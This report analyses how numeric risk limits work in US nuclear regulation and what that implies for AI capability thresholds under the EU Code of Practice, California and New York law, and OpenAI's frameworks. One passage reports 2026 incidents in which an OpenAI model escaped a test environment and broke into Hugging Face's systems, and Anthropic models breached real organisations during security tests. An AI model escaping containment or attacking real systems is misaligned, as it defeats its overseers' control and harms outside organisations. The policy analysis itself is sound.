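Aven and Vinnem (2004) proposed managing offshore risk without predefined limits, with companies choosing safety measures mainly by their cost-effectiveness in a broad sense. This resembles the British rule that operators must reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Ersdal thinks that rule is hard to apply as intended, because it depends on someone being driven to look for improvements. In practice, companies often point to cost-benefit calculations, which shift attention from protection to development. *A practical approach to the use of risk acceptance criteria*, published by the same regulator under its present name, Havtil, describes a later comparison of four ways to handle the limits in regulation, all of which had drawbacks.

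The best reason to keep a risk number, even one that rarely changes a capability threshold, is that it makes judgements visible and gives them a common unit, so they can be compared across domains and companies. The harm model that Anterola and colleagues built also identified what auditors most need to find out, which is whether safeguards reduce access for the attackers who cause most of the harm. These benefits don't depend on the number determining a capability threshold.

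Koessler and colleagues concede that a company could get the same consistency without setting a limit, by estimating the risk in each domain and spending its safety budget accordingly. The estimates also have to be good enough to compare, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that risk scores can give a false sense of precision, particularly in comparisons across domains. If the estimates for cyber and biological risk could each be wrong by a factor of ten, a company could notice that one threshold tolerates a thousand times more risk than the other, but not that it tolerates five times more. Anterola and colleagues could not produce a biological figure, so they had nothing to compare with their cyber figure. Until estimates improve, a limit can therefore make thresholds more consistent only where the mismatch is enormous.

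The argument about visibility is stronger. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU*, a review of how European countries judge industrial hazards, found that terms such as "worst case", "worst conceivable" and "worst credible" were poorly defined. Partly for this reason, countries that plan around reference accidents generally did not assess the worst ones, so they could not judge what emergency plans those would need. Terms such as "severe" and "meaningful" in AI companies' frameworks are similarly open to interpretation. A developer that has to write "1% a year" must at least decide what it is counting and over what period.

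But Norway's oil companies had explicit limits, and many of their risk analyses still became routine comparisons with those limits. According to a separate presentation by the Petroleum Safety Authority, companies used to concentrate on meeting the limits without fully reflecting the uncertainty in their analyses, and practice has since become less mechanical. The regulator had clarified in 2015 that risk includes uncertainty about the consequences. If that clarification helped, it did so by changing how companies used numbers they already had.

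A risk number that has no effect can also do harm. A company can advertise that it is within its limit when the limit is too loose to matter. Ersdal adds that spending money to meet a numeric limit may leave less for other safety work and make people less safe overall.

Publishing a risk limit alongside an estimate commits the developer to something that others can see it break. An estimate of 4% a year is useful to the public on its own, but if the developer had also published a limit of 1%, it would have to explain why it was going ahead, and others could challenge the explanation. This benefit remains even if the limit never changes a capability threshold, but it depends on someone outside the company being able to demand the explanation and see the calculation. If nobody can, publishing the estimate with its full range would serve the public almost as well, without giving the company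 a limit it could boast of meeting.

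## What happened when US nuclear regulators put numeric goals above working limits?

The GovAI proposal, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cites US nuclear regulators as an example of using risk thresholds indirectly. Since 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, has had numeric goals for the risk of death near a plant. Its staff mostly work with simpler measures linked to those goals. The goals have changed some of these measures but have had much less effect on the detailed engineering rules that plants must obey, which regulators began writing long before anyone could estimate the risk of a reactor accident.

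### Goals, not licence conditions

US law requires reactors to give the public "adequate protection", and Congress left regulators to decide what that means. They relied on cautious engineering assumptions and several independent layers of protection, known as defence in depth. Nobody had a method for estimating the remaining risk until 1975. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), a history written for the agency's expert advisory committee, traces the goals to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The committee suggested numeric goals soon afterwards, and a presidential commission then told the NRC to explain its safety philosophy better.

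The NRC proposed goals in 1982, began a two-year trial in 1983 and adopted the final version in 1986. It expressed two goals in words. Nuclear plants should add no significant risk to any individual's life or health, and their risk to society should be no worse than that of competing ways to generate electricity. Two quantitative health objectives show whether plants achieve these goals:

- For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
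- For people within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

The NRC's commissioners thought 0.1% low enough that a plant's neighbours would have no special reason to worry, but they added that a plant above it would not necessarily pose a significant extra risk. The figure therefore marks a comfortable level of safety rather than the point at which risk becomes unacceptable. The advisory committee's 1980 draft had included both a goal and a higher limit that no plant should exceed, but the commissioners adopted only goals. An AI developer's risk threshold, as GovAI and SaferAI describe it, is closer to that kind of limit than to a goal.

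The commissioners also kept the goals out of licensing. During the trial, nobody could use them to decide a licence application or argue about them in the agency's hearings. The 1986 policy allowed the staff to consider them as one factor among others. In 1990 the commissioners ruled that risk estimates were still too uncertain to serve as licensing standards, but told the staff to routinely check new rules against the goals. In *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, the agency's executive director, Travers (2001), wrote that the policy "was not a regulation" but had influenced various decisions, mainly through the guidelines for analysing new requirements on existing plants.

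### From deaths to damaged cores

Checking a plant against the health objectives requires a very detailed analysis to predict how many people near it would die. The NRC's staff therefore use two measures that depend mainly on the plant itself. Core damage frequency is how often accidents are expected to severely damage the reactor's fuel, and its benchmark is less than once in 10,000 years of operation. Large early release frequency covers only accidents that release a lot of radioactive material before people nearby can evacuate, and its benchmark is less than once in 100,000 years.

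The staff derived the second benchmark from the first health objective. White (2024), in *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, a paper for a group that promotes advanced reactors, sets out the calculation:

1. An average American's yearly risk of accidental death is about 5 in 10,000.
2. The objective allows 0.1% of that, or 5 in 10 million.
3. In the worst early release in a study of the Surry plant in Virginia, a person nearby would have about a 3% chance of prompt death.
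4. Dividing 5 in 10 million by 3% gives 1.67 in 100,000, which the staff rounded down to 1 in 100,000.

Most of the caution is in the third step. The release with the 3% figure accounted for 8% of Surry's estimated risk of prompt death. The average chance of death across the six early releases that White lists, weighted by how often each is expected to happen, is about 0.9%. Using that average would allow about 5 large early releases in 100,000 years, five times the benchmark.

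The cancer objective works out to 2 in a million a year, based on a yearly fatal cancer risk of about 2 in 1,000. The NRC's staff considered the prompt-death objective more restrictive, so they saw no need for a separate release measure for cancer.

The core damage benchmark predates the NRC's health objectives, so it was not originally calculated from them. The advisory committee's 1980 draft already contained a goal of 1 in 10,000 for the melting of a reactor's fuel, before the NRC had proposed any health objective. In 1981 an industry group supported the same figure, arguing that it would limit accidents as serious as Three Mile Island to one every several decades across all US reactors. The commissioners left it out of the 1986 policy, then called it a "very useful subsidiary benchmark" in 1990. The benchmark is consistent with the release figure of 1 in 100,000, because the NRC also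 wanted the containment, the strong building around the reactor, to fail in no more than a tenth of core-damage accidents.

### Changing a plant or adding a requirement

Plant owners sometimes ask to change their licence conditions, for example to run for a limited time with one of several back-up systems out of service. NRC guidance on such requests compares the added risk with figures that depend on the plant's existing risk. All frequencies in the table are per year of reactor operation.

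| Added core damage frequency | Added large early release frequency | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1 million | Below 1 in 10 million | Considers it without requiring the plant's total |
| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | Considers it only if the plant's total is below the benchmark |
| Above 1 in 100,000 | Above 1 in 1 million | Does not normally consider it |

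The NRC describes the lines between these categories as "intentionally blurry" in its guidance, because it wants discretion and the estimates are too approximate to settle a close case. Even with a good risk estimate, the owner must address seven questions about defence in depth, such as whether the change would make human error more likely or let one fault disable several systems.

The lines become strict when plant owners approve their own changes. An owner whose change exceeds the figures can't treat them as met, but may send the NRC more information and ask for approval. Only the regulator has discretion to treat the lines as approximate, which removes much of the danger that a company will decide a number doesn't apply to it. Under GovAI's proposal, the developer has that discretion.

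The goals also make it harder for the NRC to add requirements at existing plants whose estimated risk is already low. The NRC can always require whatever is needed for adequate protection. Any further requirement must substantially increase safety and be worth its cost, and the staff screen it against the safety goals before they compare costs and benefits. A cut in core damage frequency of at least 1 in 10,000 counts as clearly substantial, but a plant that meets the benchmark already has a total frequency below that, so no requirement could cut it by that much. The staff can still make a case for smaller improvements, and they look harder at accidents in which the containment has more than a 10% chance of failing early.

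### Decisions the numbers changed, and some they did not

The health objectives clearly affected a working measure in 1993. The 1986 policy had suggested that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of operation, but it did not define "large". The staff spent years trying to define it and found that, at this frequency, any definition would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives. The advisory committee concluded that a large-release measure would either replace the safety goals or, if made consistent with them, be redundant, and the commissioners ended the work. If the objectives had been thousands of times stricter, the staff would not have had this reason to drop the measure.

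Four years later the staff chose a benchmark of 1 in 100,000 for large early releases. They said existing risk studies showed that this value was needed to meet the prompt-death objective "without undue conservatism". The new benchmark was ten times looser than the old suggestion, although it left out releases slow enough for people to evacuate. In both decisions the NRC relaxed the lower tier because of the numbers in the upper tier.

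The existing goals also gave the commissioners a reason not to set stricter ones. By 1990, reactor designers were aiming for a core damage frequency of 1 in 100,000 in new plants. The commissioners praised this target but refused to make it the NRC's standard for new designs. The staff could still propose extra requirements if new designs needed them to meet the safety goals.

A similar dispute followed the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan. In 2012 the NRC's staff recommended filtered vents for US reactors with containments like Fukushima's, so that operators could relieve pressure in an accident while trapping much of the radioactive material. The staff's calculations did not show that the measurable benefits justified the cost, partly because the estimated chance of a severe accident was so low. The staff based its recommendation on defence in depth instead. The commissioners ordered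 vents that could work in a severe accident but did not require filters. In 2015 they dropped plans for a further rule after the staff estimated that the risk to people living near the plants was already far below the health objectives. The low estimated risk was one argument against the filters, though not the only one.

Better estimates of deaths could not have settled whether the NRC should also have a goal for damage to land and property, because that disagreement was about which harms should count. NRC staff pointed out in 1997 that Chernobyl showed how much harm contaminated land can do to a society, yet both health objectives count only deaths. After Fukushima, the advisory committee wanted the agency to explore broader changes. In 2013 the commissioners chose instead to update the guidance on costs and benefits, and said that economic harm should not have the same regulatory status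 as adequate protection of health and safety.

The benchmarks also stayed the same when the statistics behind them changed. White reports that the rate of accidental death in the US rose from 5 in 10,000 in 2016 to 6.8 in 10,000 in 2022, mostly because of drug overdoses. Cancer deaths fell from 2 in 1,000 in 1999 to 1.4 in 1,000 in 2022. Applying the 0.1% rule strictly would have loosened the prompt-death objective by about a third and tightened the cancer objective by nearly a third. But the guidance for advanced reactors that the NRC endorsed in 2020 still used the old figures of 5 in 10 million and 2 in a million.

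Leaving the prompt-death figure alone was sensible, since an overdose epidemic is a poor reason to let reactors become more dangerous. White also doubts that overdoses belong among the accidents to which Americans are "generally exposed". The cancer figure is harder to defend. White considers a baseline of 1.5 to 2 in 1,000 reasonable, but a higher baseline makes the limit looser. Asian and Pacific Islander Americans had a cancer death rate of about 0.9 in 1,000 in 2022, so the 2-in-a-million objective allows an added risk of about 0.22% of their baseline, more than twice the intended share. Any AI risk limit defined as a fraction of everyday risk would have the same problem, because someone would have to decide whose everyday risk to use and when to update it.

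### Objections and replies

In 1987, the advisory committee that first proposed the goals concluded that nobody could calculate precise values of risk, because of patchy data, poorly understood physics and analyses that inevitably leave things out. Its answer was to build margins into the rules. It also argued that the staff would make more consistent decisions with the goals than without them. The 1983–85 trial gives this some support, since the staff compared several past decisions with the goals and found that they mostly agreed. But the result depended on how the staff applied the goals and treated the uncertainties, so the trial was not a very hard test.

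The estimates also leave out some hazards. The commissioners excluded sabotage from the 1983 policy because they saw no basis for measuring its risk, but they promised to do everything necessary to keep that risk low. The risks from earthquakes and other outside events are often so uncertain that the staff supplement the numbers with qualitative judgement. The commissioners accepted that how well a plant is run matters greatly to safety and is hard to quantify. They answered most of these gaps by saying that the goals add to the engineering rules and do not replace them. That is a good reply, but it means that the public's protection from these hazards comes from the rules rather than the numeric goals.

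Critics can also say that the goals are too easy to meet. By 1990, a sample of plants already had estimated risks below the health objectives. In the Surry study, the estimated risk of prompt death was about 1.6 in 100 million a year, roughly a thirtieth of the objective. Estimates for new designs are at least ten times lower than for existing plants. The commissioners said that the 1990 results might or might not mean the rules were too strict.

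The advisory committee had meant the goals to test whether the rules as a whole make plants safe enough, so by its standard a comfortable pass is a good result. It also proposed continuing risk studies of individual plants as a sample for checking the rules. The goals are therefore useful as an audit, but they will rarely lead to stricter rules if every plant passes by a wide margin.

In 1998 the commissioners warned that too many quantitative guidelines would make the safety goal policy "overly prescriptive", according to a staff paper, NRC (1999). In 2000 they approved plans to write the core damage and release benchmarks into the policy, but in 2001 they rejected the finished text. The policy statement has not changed since 1986, although the staff regularly use both benchmarks.

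The same argument returned when the NRC began writing rules for new kinds of reactor. In 2023 its staff proposed making the health objectives a licensing requirement for the first time. White objected that every applicant would in effect need a detailed risk assessment, even if it could show that its reactor was safe another way. In March 2024 the commissioners rejected the proposal and asked instead for a "comprehensive plant risk metric" as one requirement among several. The rule the NRC proposed that October would require a numeric risk metric but let applicants develop their own, subject to the NRC's approval.

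### What carries over to AI

The advisory committee said that a lower-level measure should be consistent with the one above it, simpler to use, understandable to the public and not so strict that it amounts to a new policy. This advice applies well to AI capability thresholds. The NRC's practice of checking whole sets of rules against its goals would also transfer to AI. A regulator could estimate the total risk from all models that pass companies' capability thresholds, without estimating it for every release.

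But the precedent is limited, because core damage frequency is not much like a capability threshold. It is still an estimated probability, so deriving it from the health objectives turns one risk number into another. An engineering rule is a closer match to a capability threshold, because an inspector can check it without estimating risk. The NRC didn't derive its main body of engineering rules from the health objectives. Its experience shows that a risk number can change other risk measures and influence which requirements a regulator adds, but provides little evidence on whether such a number can determine the score a model is allowed to reach on a test.

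The NRC's estimates also rest on evidence that AI developers lack. Reactor risk assessments use failure rates for pumps, valves and other equipment, and records of how often accidents begin. In 1988 the NRC asked every reactor owner to look for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident, and by 1995 most had produced risk assessments of varying quality. Engineering societies have since written a standard for these assessments, the industry runs peer reviews, and NRC staff check the results more closely when a decision depends on them. An AI company can estimate the chance that its model helps an attacker, but no agency has decades of similar estimates to compare it with.

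The NRC based its derived measures on large water-cooled plants, and they are hard to transfer to other reactors even though reactor designs change slowly. White points out that a 5-megawatt reactor would hold several orders of magnitude less radioactive material, so a large release from it would mean something quite different. Developers replace leading AI models within months, and the way people use them changes too, so a derived capability threshold would probably need checking far more often than a reactor measure.

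The exclusion of sabotage matters even more for AI. The NRC applied its numeric goals to accidents and handled deliberate attacks separately, because it saw no way to estimate how often they would happen. The best-developed risk models for AI cover deliberate harms, namely cyberattacks and engineered epidemics. For a rare attack with no past cases, a regulator following the NRC's example would probably use security rules and defence in depth instead of a numeric risk goal.

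## What do regulators require: a risk number, capability tiers or both?

US nuclear regulators set numeric goals but kept them out of licensing. The European Union has set no numeric goal for AI. Developers who sign its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must define capability tiers, estimate risk, and hold back a model whose risk is not acceptable, but they don't have to define acceptable risk numerically. California and New York laws set numeric thresholds only for the severity of harm.

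### What the EU Code asks for

The AI Act obliges developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". They can show that they comply by following the Code, a voluntary document published on 10 July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it, but Meta refused. According to *AI Act* (2025), a guide by the law firm UGGC Avocats, companies outside the Code will have to prove compliance in other ways and face stricter checks.

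Independent experts drafted the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* on the assumption that it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. Its Measure 4.1 requires developers to set measurable "systemic risk tiers" for each systemic risk they identify. The tiers must be "defined in terms of model capabilities, and may additionally incorporate model propensities, risk estimates" or other suitable metrics. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached.

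A developer that used only a risk number would therefore break the rules for the four risks that the Code names: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. For any other systemic risk, a developer may use different criteria if capability tiers don't suit the risk, and these could include a numeric limit. The Code makes the lower tier of GovAI's scheme compulsory and leaves the upper one optional.

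Under Measure 3.4, signatories must also "estimate the probability and severity of harm for the systemic risk", but the estimates "may be quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative". A developer can choose any of the formats given as examples, such as a score of "moderate" or "critical", a grid that combines "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high", or a grid of percentages and euros.

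The Code links capability tiers to risk by requiring a developer to explain how its use of the tiers "ensures that each identified systemic risk" and the overall systemic risk are acceptable. The developer must also add a safety margin that accounts for capabilities the tests failed to elicit, safeguards that people get around, and the past accuracy of similar assessments. By that standard, biological risk would need a wide margin, because forecasters badly misjudged both the virology test and the laboratory trial. The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but doesn't specify its size.

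If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must restrict, withhold, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, improve its safeguards and assess the risk again before going ahead.

### Does a duty to justify do the work of a number?

The Code calls for the risk R and the capability threshold C from the earlier formula, but not the limit L. In the Code's glossary, a tier "corresponds to a certain level of systemic risk", so each capability tier is supposed to stand for an amount of risk, but the developer doesn't have to write that amount down.

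Part of the test for a binding threshold still applies, because new evidence about the size of a risk can force a developer to reassess its tiers. The developer must assess its whole framework at least every 12 months after release, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think the framework is no longer adequate. Those grounds include a serious incident or near miss with a similar model, weaker safeguards, or a material change in the risk. The Code also lists the number and motivation of malicious actors among the sources of risk, so the invented example, in which attackers became ten times more active while the model stayed the same, would count as a reason to reassess.

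Two incidents in the summer of 2026 look like such grounds. An OpenAI model escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Both companies have signed the Code, so if they judged that the incidents made their frameworks inadequate, they could not wait for the yearly review.

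The other part of the test doesn't work because there is no risk limit to tighten or loosen. Nobody can tell whether a developer's cyber tier would move if the developer accepted a tenth as much risk, because nobody knows how much risk it accepts now.

Verbal estimates also make it easy to leave a tier unchanged when the risk rises. In the invented example, a model that can solve tasks up to task 25 brings the yearly chance of a successful attack to about 3% when attackers make 20 attempts a year, and to about 26% when they make 200. A developer could call both "unlikely", a word the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses for any probability up to 33%. The Code doesn't define where one label ends and the next begins, so a risk can grow almost ninefold without changing its place in the grid.

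The requirement to judge the overall risk is harder to meet with verbal ratings. A developer can add a 1% chance of a mass-casualty cyberattack to a 0.5% chance of an engineered epidemic, but it can't add two risks rated "moderate". A developer that took this requirement seriously would probably adopt a common unit, which is the main thing a risk number provides.

There is a good argument that a regulator can manage without a number. US nuclear regulators gave "adequate protection" its meaning through decades of rules and decisions. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, could do the same for "acceptable" by rejecting some justifications and publishing its reasons. It has a basis for doing so, since the Code requires tiers to be "appropriate" and tells signatories to interpret its terms in light of its aim of reducing systemic risk. The Code also requires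 "at least state-of-the-art" risk estimation methods. If numeric estimates became standard at the forefront of research, the Office might argue that a one-word score was no longer enough, although a developer could point to the sentence in the Code that allows one.

Until the Office makes such decisions, each company measures its justification against its own idea of acceptable risk. In the Tech Policy Press article *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) objects that the Code requires developers to justify their tiers but lets them decide what counts as an adequate justification. She proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points where developers make value judgements, and that developers explain their choice at each. She doesn't want regulators to fix the standard, because the technology moves too fast.

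One of her examples affects whether a model is judged to have crossed a capability threshold. When GPT-6 Astra refused a task in a test of dangerous abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This cautious choice risks overestimating the model's abilities rather than underestimating them. Another company could choose differently and get a lower score for the same model. Her list would expose that difference, but it wouldn't establish how much risk is too much.

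### How the unacceptable tier disappeared

None of the Code's three public drafts required a numeric estimate of risk. The December 2024 draft came closest to defining an upper tier.

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (November 2024) favoured "if-then" rules, under which a model with a certain capability must have certain safeguards. One of its vice-chairs was Markus Anderljung, a co-author of GovAI's two-tier proposal. As an example of what the Code could do, the draft suggested that indicators for severe risks might require a developer to reduce the risk or to "robustly demonstrate an extremely rare likelihood of severe risk eventuating". This was a standard for likelihood, but it had no figure.

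The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) kept that sentence and also required developers to define, for each identified risk, at least one tier that marked the risk as unacceptable, possibly before counting any safeguards, and to explain their choice. A draft performance indicator set a target of 100% of risks having such a tier. The table compares this draft with the final text.

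| | Second draft, December 2024 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What may define a tier | Capabilities, harmful scenarios, expected harm, the scale and type of use, or a mix | Capabilities; risk estimates and other metrics are optional additions |
| Compulsory tier | One at which the risk would be unacceptable | One that the model has not reached |
| Comparison between companies | A fixed and comparable scale, where possible | No common scale |
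| Guidance on the level of risk | Tiers follow AI Office guidance where it exists, including on the unacceptable level | Signatories read the whole chapter together with any AI Office guidance |
| Form of risk estimates | Quantitative or qualitative | Quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative |

The second draft would have let a developer meet the rule on tiers with only a risk threshold, stated as an amount of expected harm. The final Code does not allow this for the named risks. It also no longer requires a tier that marks unacceptable risk, only one that the developer's current model has not reached. A developer can meet this requirement by adding a higher tier each time its models reach the top one, as long as it can justify the safeguards at each step. However, the final Code is stricter about measurability, overall risk and what the safety margin must cover.

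The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) dropped every performance indicator, and the chairs told readers not to expect any in the final version. It also replaced the sentence about an "extremely rare likelihood" with a commitment that developers would keep risks "within acceptable levels". The idea of an unacceptable tier survived for the time being. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, wrote a sample framework based on this draft, with an "unacceptable systemic risk tier" for each type of risk. Its cyber tier described an ability to carry out attacks autonomously, so even this tier was a capability threshold labelled as a risk tier.

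Comments on the drafts conflicted. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, called parts of the text "overly complex, inflexible" and said they went beyond the AI Act. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025) welcomed some updates but objected to the choice of risks and to weaker transparency requirements, which it said would hurt smaller organisations. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, supported rules that bind the developers of the underlying models, and compared this to regulating the safety of a car engine instead of certifying every car that uses it. These comments focused more on the burden, scope and openness of the rules than on how much risk is acceptable.

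The first draft would have required a developer's report on a model to match the internal document the developer had used to make its decision. Some respondents objected that lawyers would then insist on approving research into systemic risks before staff could begin it. The chairs removed the requirement and asked for the reasoning behind the decision instead. The worry was reasonable, but the change makes it harder to check how a threshold was derived, because a developer can more easily choose the threshold first and write the justification afterwards.

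### Who can check the justification

Each signatory sends the AI Office its full framework within five business days of approving it internally. By the time a model goes on the market, the Office should also have a report that explains in detail why the risk is acceptable, what safety margin the developer used, and under what conditions the argument would fail. If the Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, most of this report may arrive up to 15 business days late, but the justification is still due on time.

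Those failure conditions are probably the most useful part. If a developer writes that its argument depends on few attackers getting past its filters, the regulator knows what to watch. The developer must update the report if that assumption fails, and at least every six months for its most capable models unless an exemption applies.

The public sees much less. Companies must publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information and details whose disclosure would weaken safeguards. A report summary must describe the results of the risk assessment at a high level, but it does not have to explain why the company set a tier where it did.

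AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* argues that the public summaries allow scrutiny, and that the tiers are valuable because companies must decide in advance which capabilities would be unacceptable. CSET, the Georgetown centre that also published Lohn's brief, similarly argues that although developers choose how much risk to accept, fixing the criteria beforehand stops them from changing their tolerance just before a release.

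The text only partly supports this. A developer need not approve its framework until two weeks before the model goes on sale, by which time it will usually know how the model performs. It may also update the framework later if it records how and why, which would let the AI Office notice a change that suits the developer. The Office also receives forecasts of when the developer expects to exceed the highest tier its models have reached, so it could see whether the developer keeps setting new tiers just above its next model's capabilities.

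Two of the Code's provisions compare new models with existing ones. A developer may treat a model that was on the market before the Code's publication as a "safe reference model", subject to other conditions, and a new model that is similarly safe is exempt from some duties, including public summaries. The security rules do not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. Both provisions save effort on models that seem to add little danger, but they treat the risk from existing models as a baseline without anyone having shown that it was acceptable. The second would also exempt increasingly capable models as open models improve.

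People outside the Office have few ways to challenge a weak tier. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), the public complaints tool does not cover the obligations of general-purpose models. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain about its developer, and staff or contractors can report anonymously through a whistleblower channel. A researcher who suspected from the published summary that a company had chosen a tier to suit a launch date would therefore have no formal way to report it, though an employee who knew could tell the Office.

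Under the Code, companies should have a board-level body that oversees risk, an executive who monitors it and does not also run research or products, and someone who provides independent assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from October, interprets these duties and adds a checklist. It should help companies work out who signs off a judgement that risk is acceptable, but not what that judgement should be.

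### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own tests of a model, require corrective measures, and fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Commission used the first of these powers, requests for information, within the month. Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August and gives their title as "Simple request for information". Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August and describes two sets. One covered safety, security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they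 included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

By October the Commission was reviewing the replies. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic news report, says more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones, had replied about safety and security, which doesn't quite match Mondaq's division. The report stresses that a request does not mean a company has broken the law.

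The published descriptions are too general to show whether the Office asked any developer why it set its tiers where it did. Security and monitoring are easier to start with, because an official can compare a company's documents with what it does. Judging a tier takes specialists who can redo part of the risk model. When the Code came out, its chairs urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff and to pay more for technical experts, as the UK's AI Security Institute does. The Office now has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which could in principle advise on what level of risk is acceptable. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies.

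Beyond deciding individual cases, the Office could publish a reference level of risk, or at least define "unlikely". It could do so without amending the Code, because signatories must read the Code together with the Office's guidance. This would restore something like the common scale in the second draft.

### California and New York

US states have instead put a number for severity in the law itself. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly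 revenue must publish a framework explaining how they set and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose such a risk, and how they apply safeguards.

California therefore requires capability thresholds but only partly defines a risk threshold. The law specifies how severe the harm must be, but describes its likelihood only as "foreseeable and material". By Righetti's estimates, a model that crossed both of his biological thresholds would add almost one percentage point to the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills far more than 50 people. A developer could reasonably call that increase material, and could treat an increase of one in a million as too small to matter, but the statute doesn't specify where between the two a threshold should go.

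The severity figures still have some effect. If California lowered its $1 billion figure to $100 million, developers would have to consider smaller cyberattacks, and a model might need safeguards at a lower level of capability. Anterola and colleagues could use the figure as a benchmark for the same reason. But a developer that ignored the change when setting its thresholds would not clearly be in breach, because the law mainly enforces the developer's own framework.

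New York's RAISE Act initially went further. The version its legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It expressed the limit on risk in words, much like "acceptable" in the EU Code, and would have applied it directly to each release. Later amendments removed the prohibition and brought the law close to California's, which also combines a numeric severity with an unquantified likelihood. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

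The states and the EU also differ in who can see the reasoning behind a company's thresholds. California requires the largest developers to publish their frameworks, with redactions, so anyone can compare their thresholds, but it doesn't require them to show that those thresholds keep risk acceptable. The EU requires developers to justify their thresholds to the regulator, but not to the public. Neither law therefore gives outside researchers the information they would need to check how a company derived its thresholds.

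## Do developers state a risk number above their capability thresholds?

The laws described above leave developers free to say what likelihood of catastrophe they are willing to accept. SaferAI graded 12 company frameworks in 2025 and found that none gave this likelihood as a number. The newer frameworks from OpenAI and Anthropic also describe it only in words. Several companies do say how severe a harm must be before they count it.

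### OpenAI: two severity figures, one set of thresholds

OpenAI's own policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with California and EU law, uses California's figures of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident.

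The Preparedness Framework sets two capability thresholds in each area, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, High means a model can automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or automate finding and exploiting software flaws that matter in practice. Critical means it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. In biology, High means a model gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. Critical means it can help an expert create a dangerous new threat, or complete the work without people. The Governance Framework calls these levels Tier 2 and Tier 3 and describes them in almost the same words.

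OpenAI therefore has two severity figures, at least 100 times apart in dollars, above the same cyber and biology thresholds. If the severity figure helped set those thresholds, we would expect the lower figure to come with lower thresholds. OpenAI could reply that harms of either size become realistic at about the same level of ability, but it has published no calculation to support this. By this report's test, the severity figure looks decorative for these thresholds.

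The figure probably affects which dangers OpenAI tracks more than where it sets the thresholds. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a capability only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Changing the definition of "severe" could therefore add or remove a whole area without moving the thresholds in the others.

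Neither document sets a limit on the likelihood of harm. Under the Preparedness Framework, safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Under the Governance Framework, OpenAI holds back a model if its remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", but does not say what those levels are. OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, from loss of control and from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but also that it estimates risks, where practicable, "using risk tiers" that describe what a model can do. An estimate in that form is just a capability tier, so nobody could use it to check whether the tier is set at the right level.

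OpenAI records a justification for accepting each model's risks, including the conditions under which the justification would fail, as the EU Code requires. Its public framework does not include these justifications. The framework also sets no tiers for harmful manipulation, one of the four risks for which the Code requires them, because OpenAI considers monitoring after release a better remedy. Unless the confidential version sent to the AI Office contains such tiers, the framework appears to fall short of the Code.

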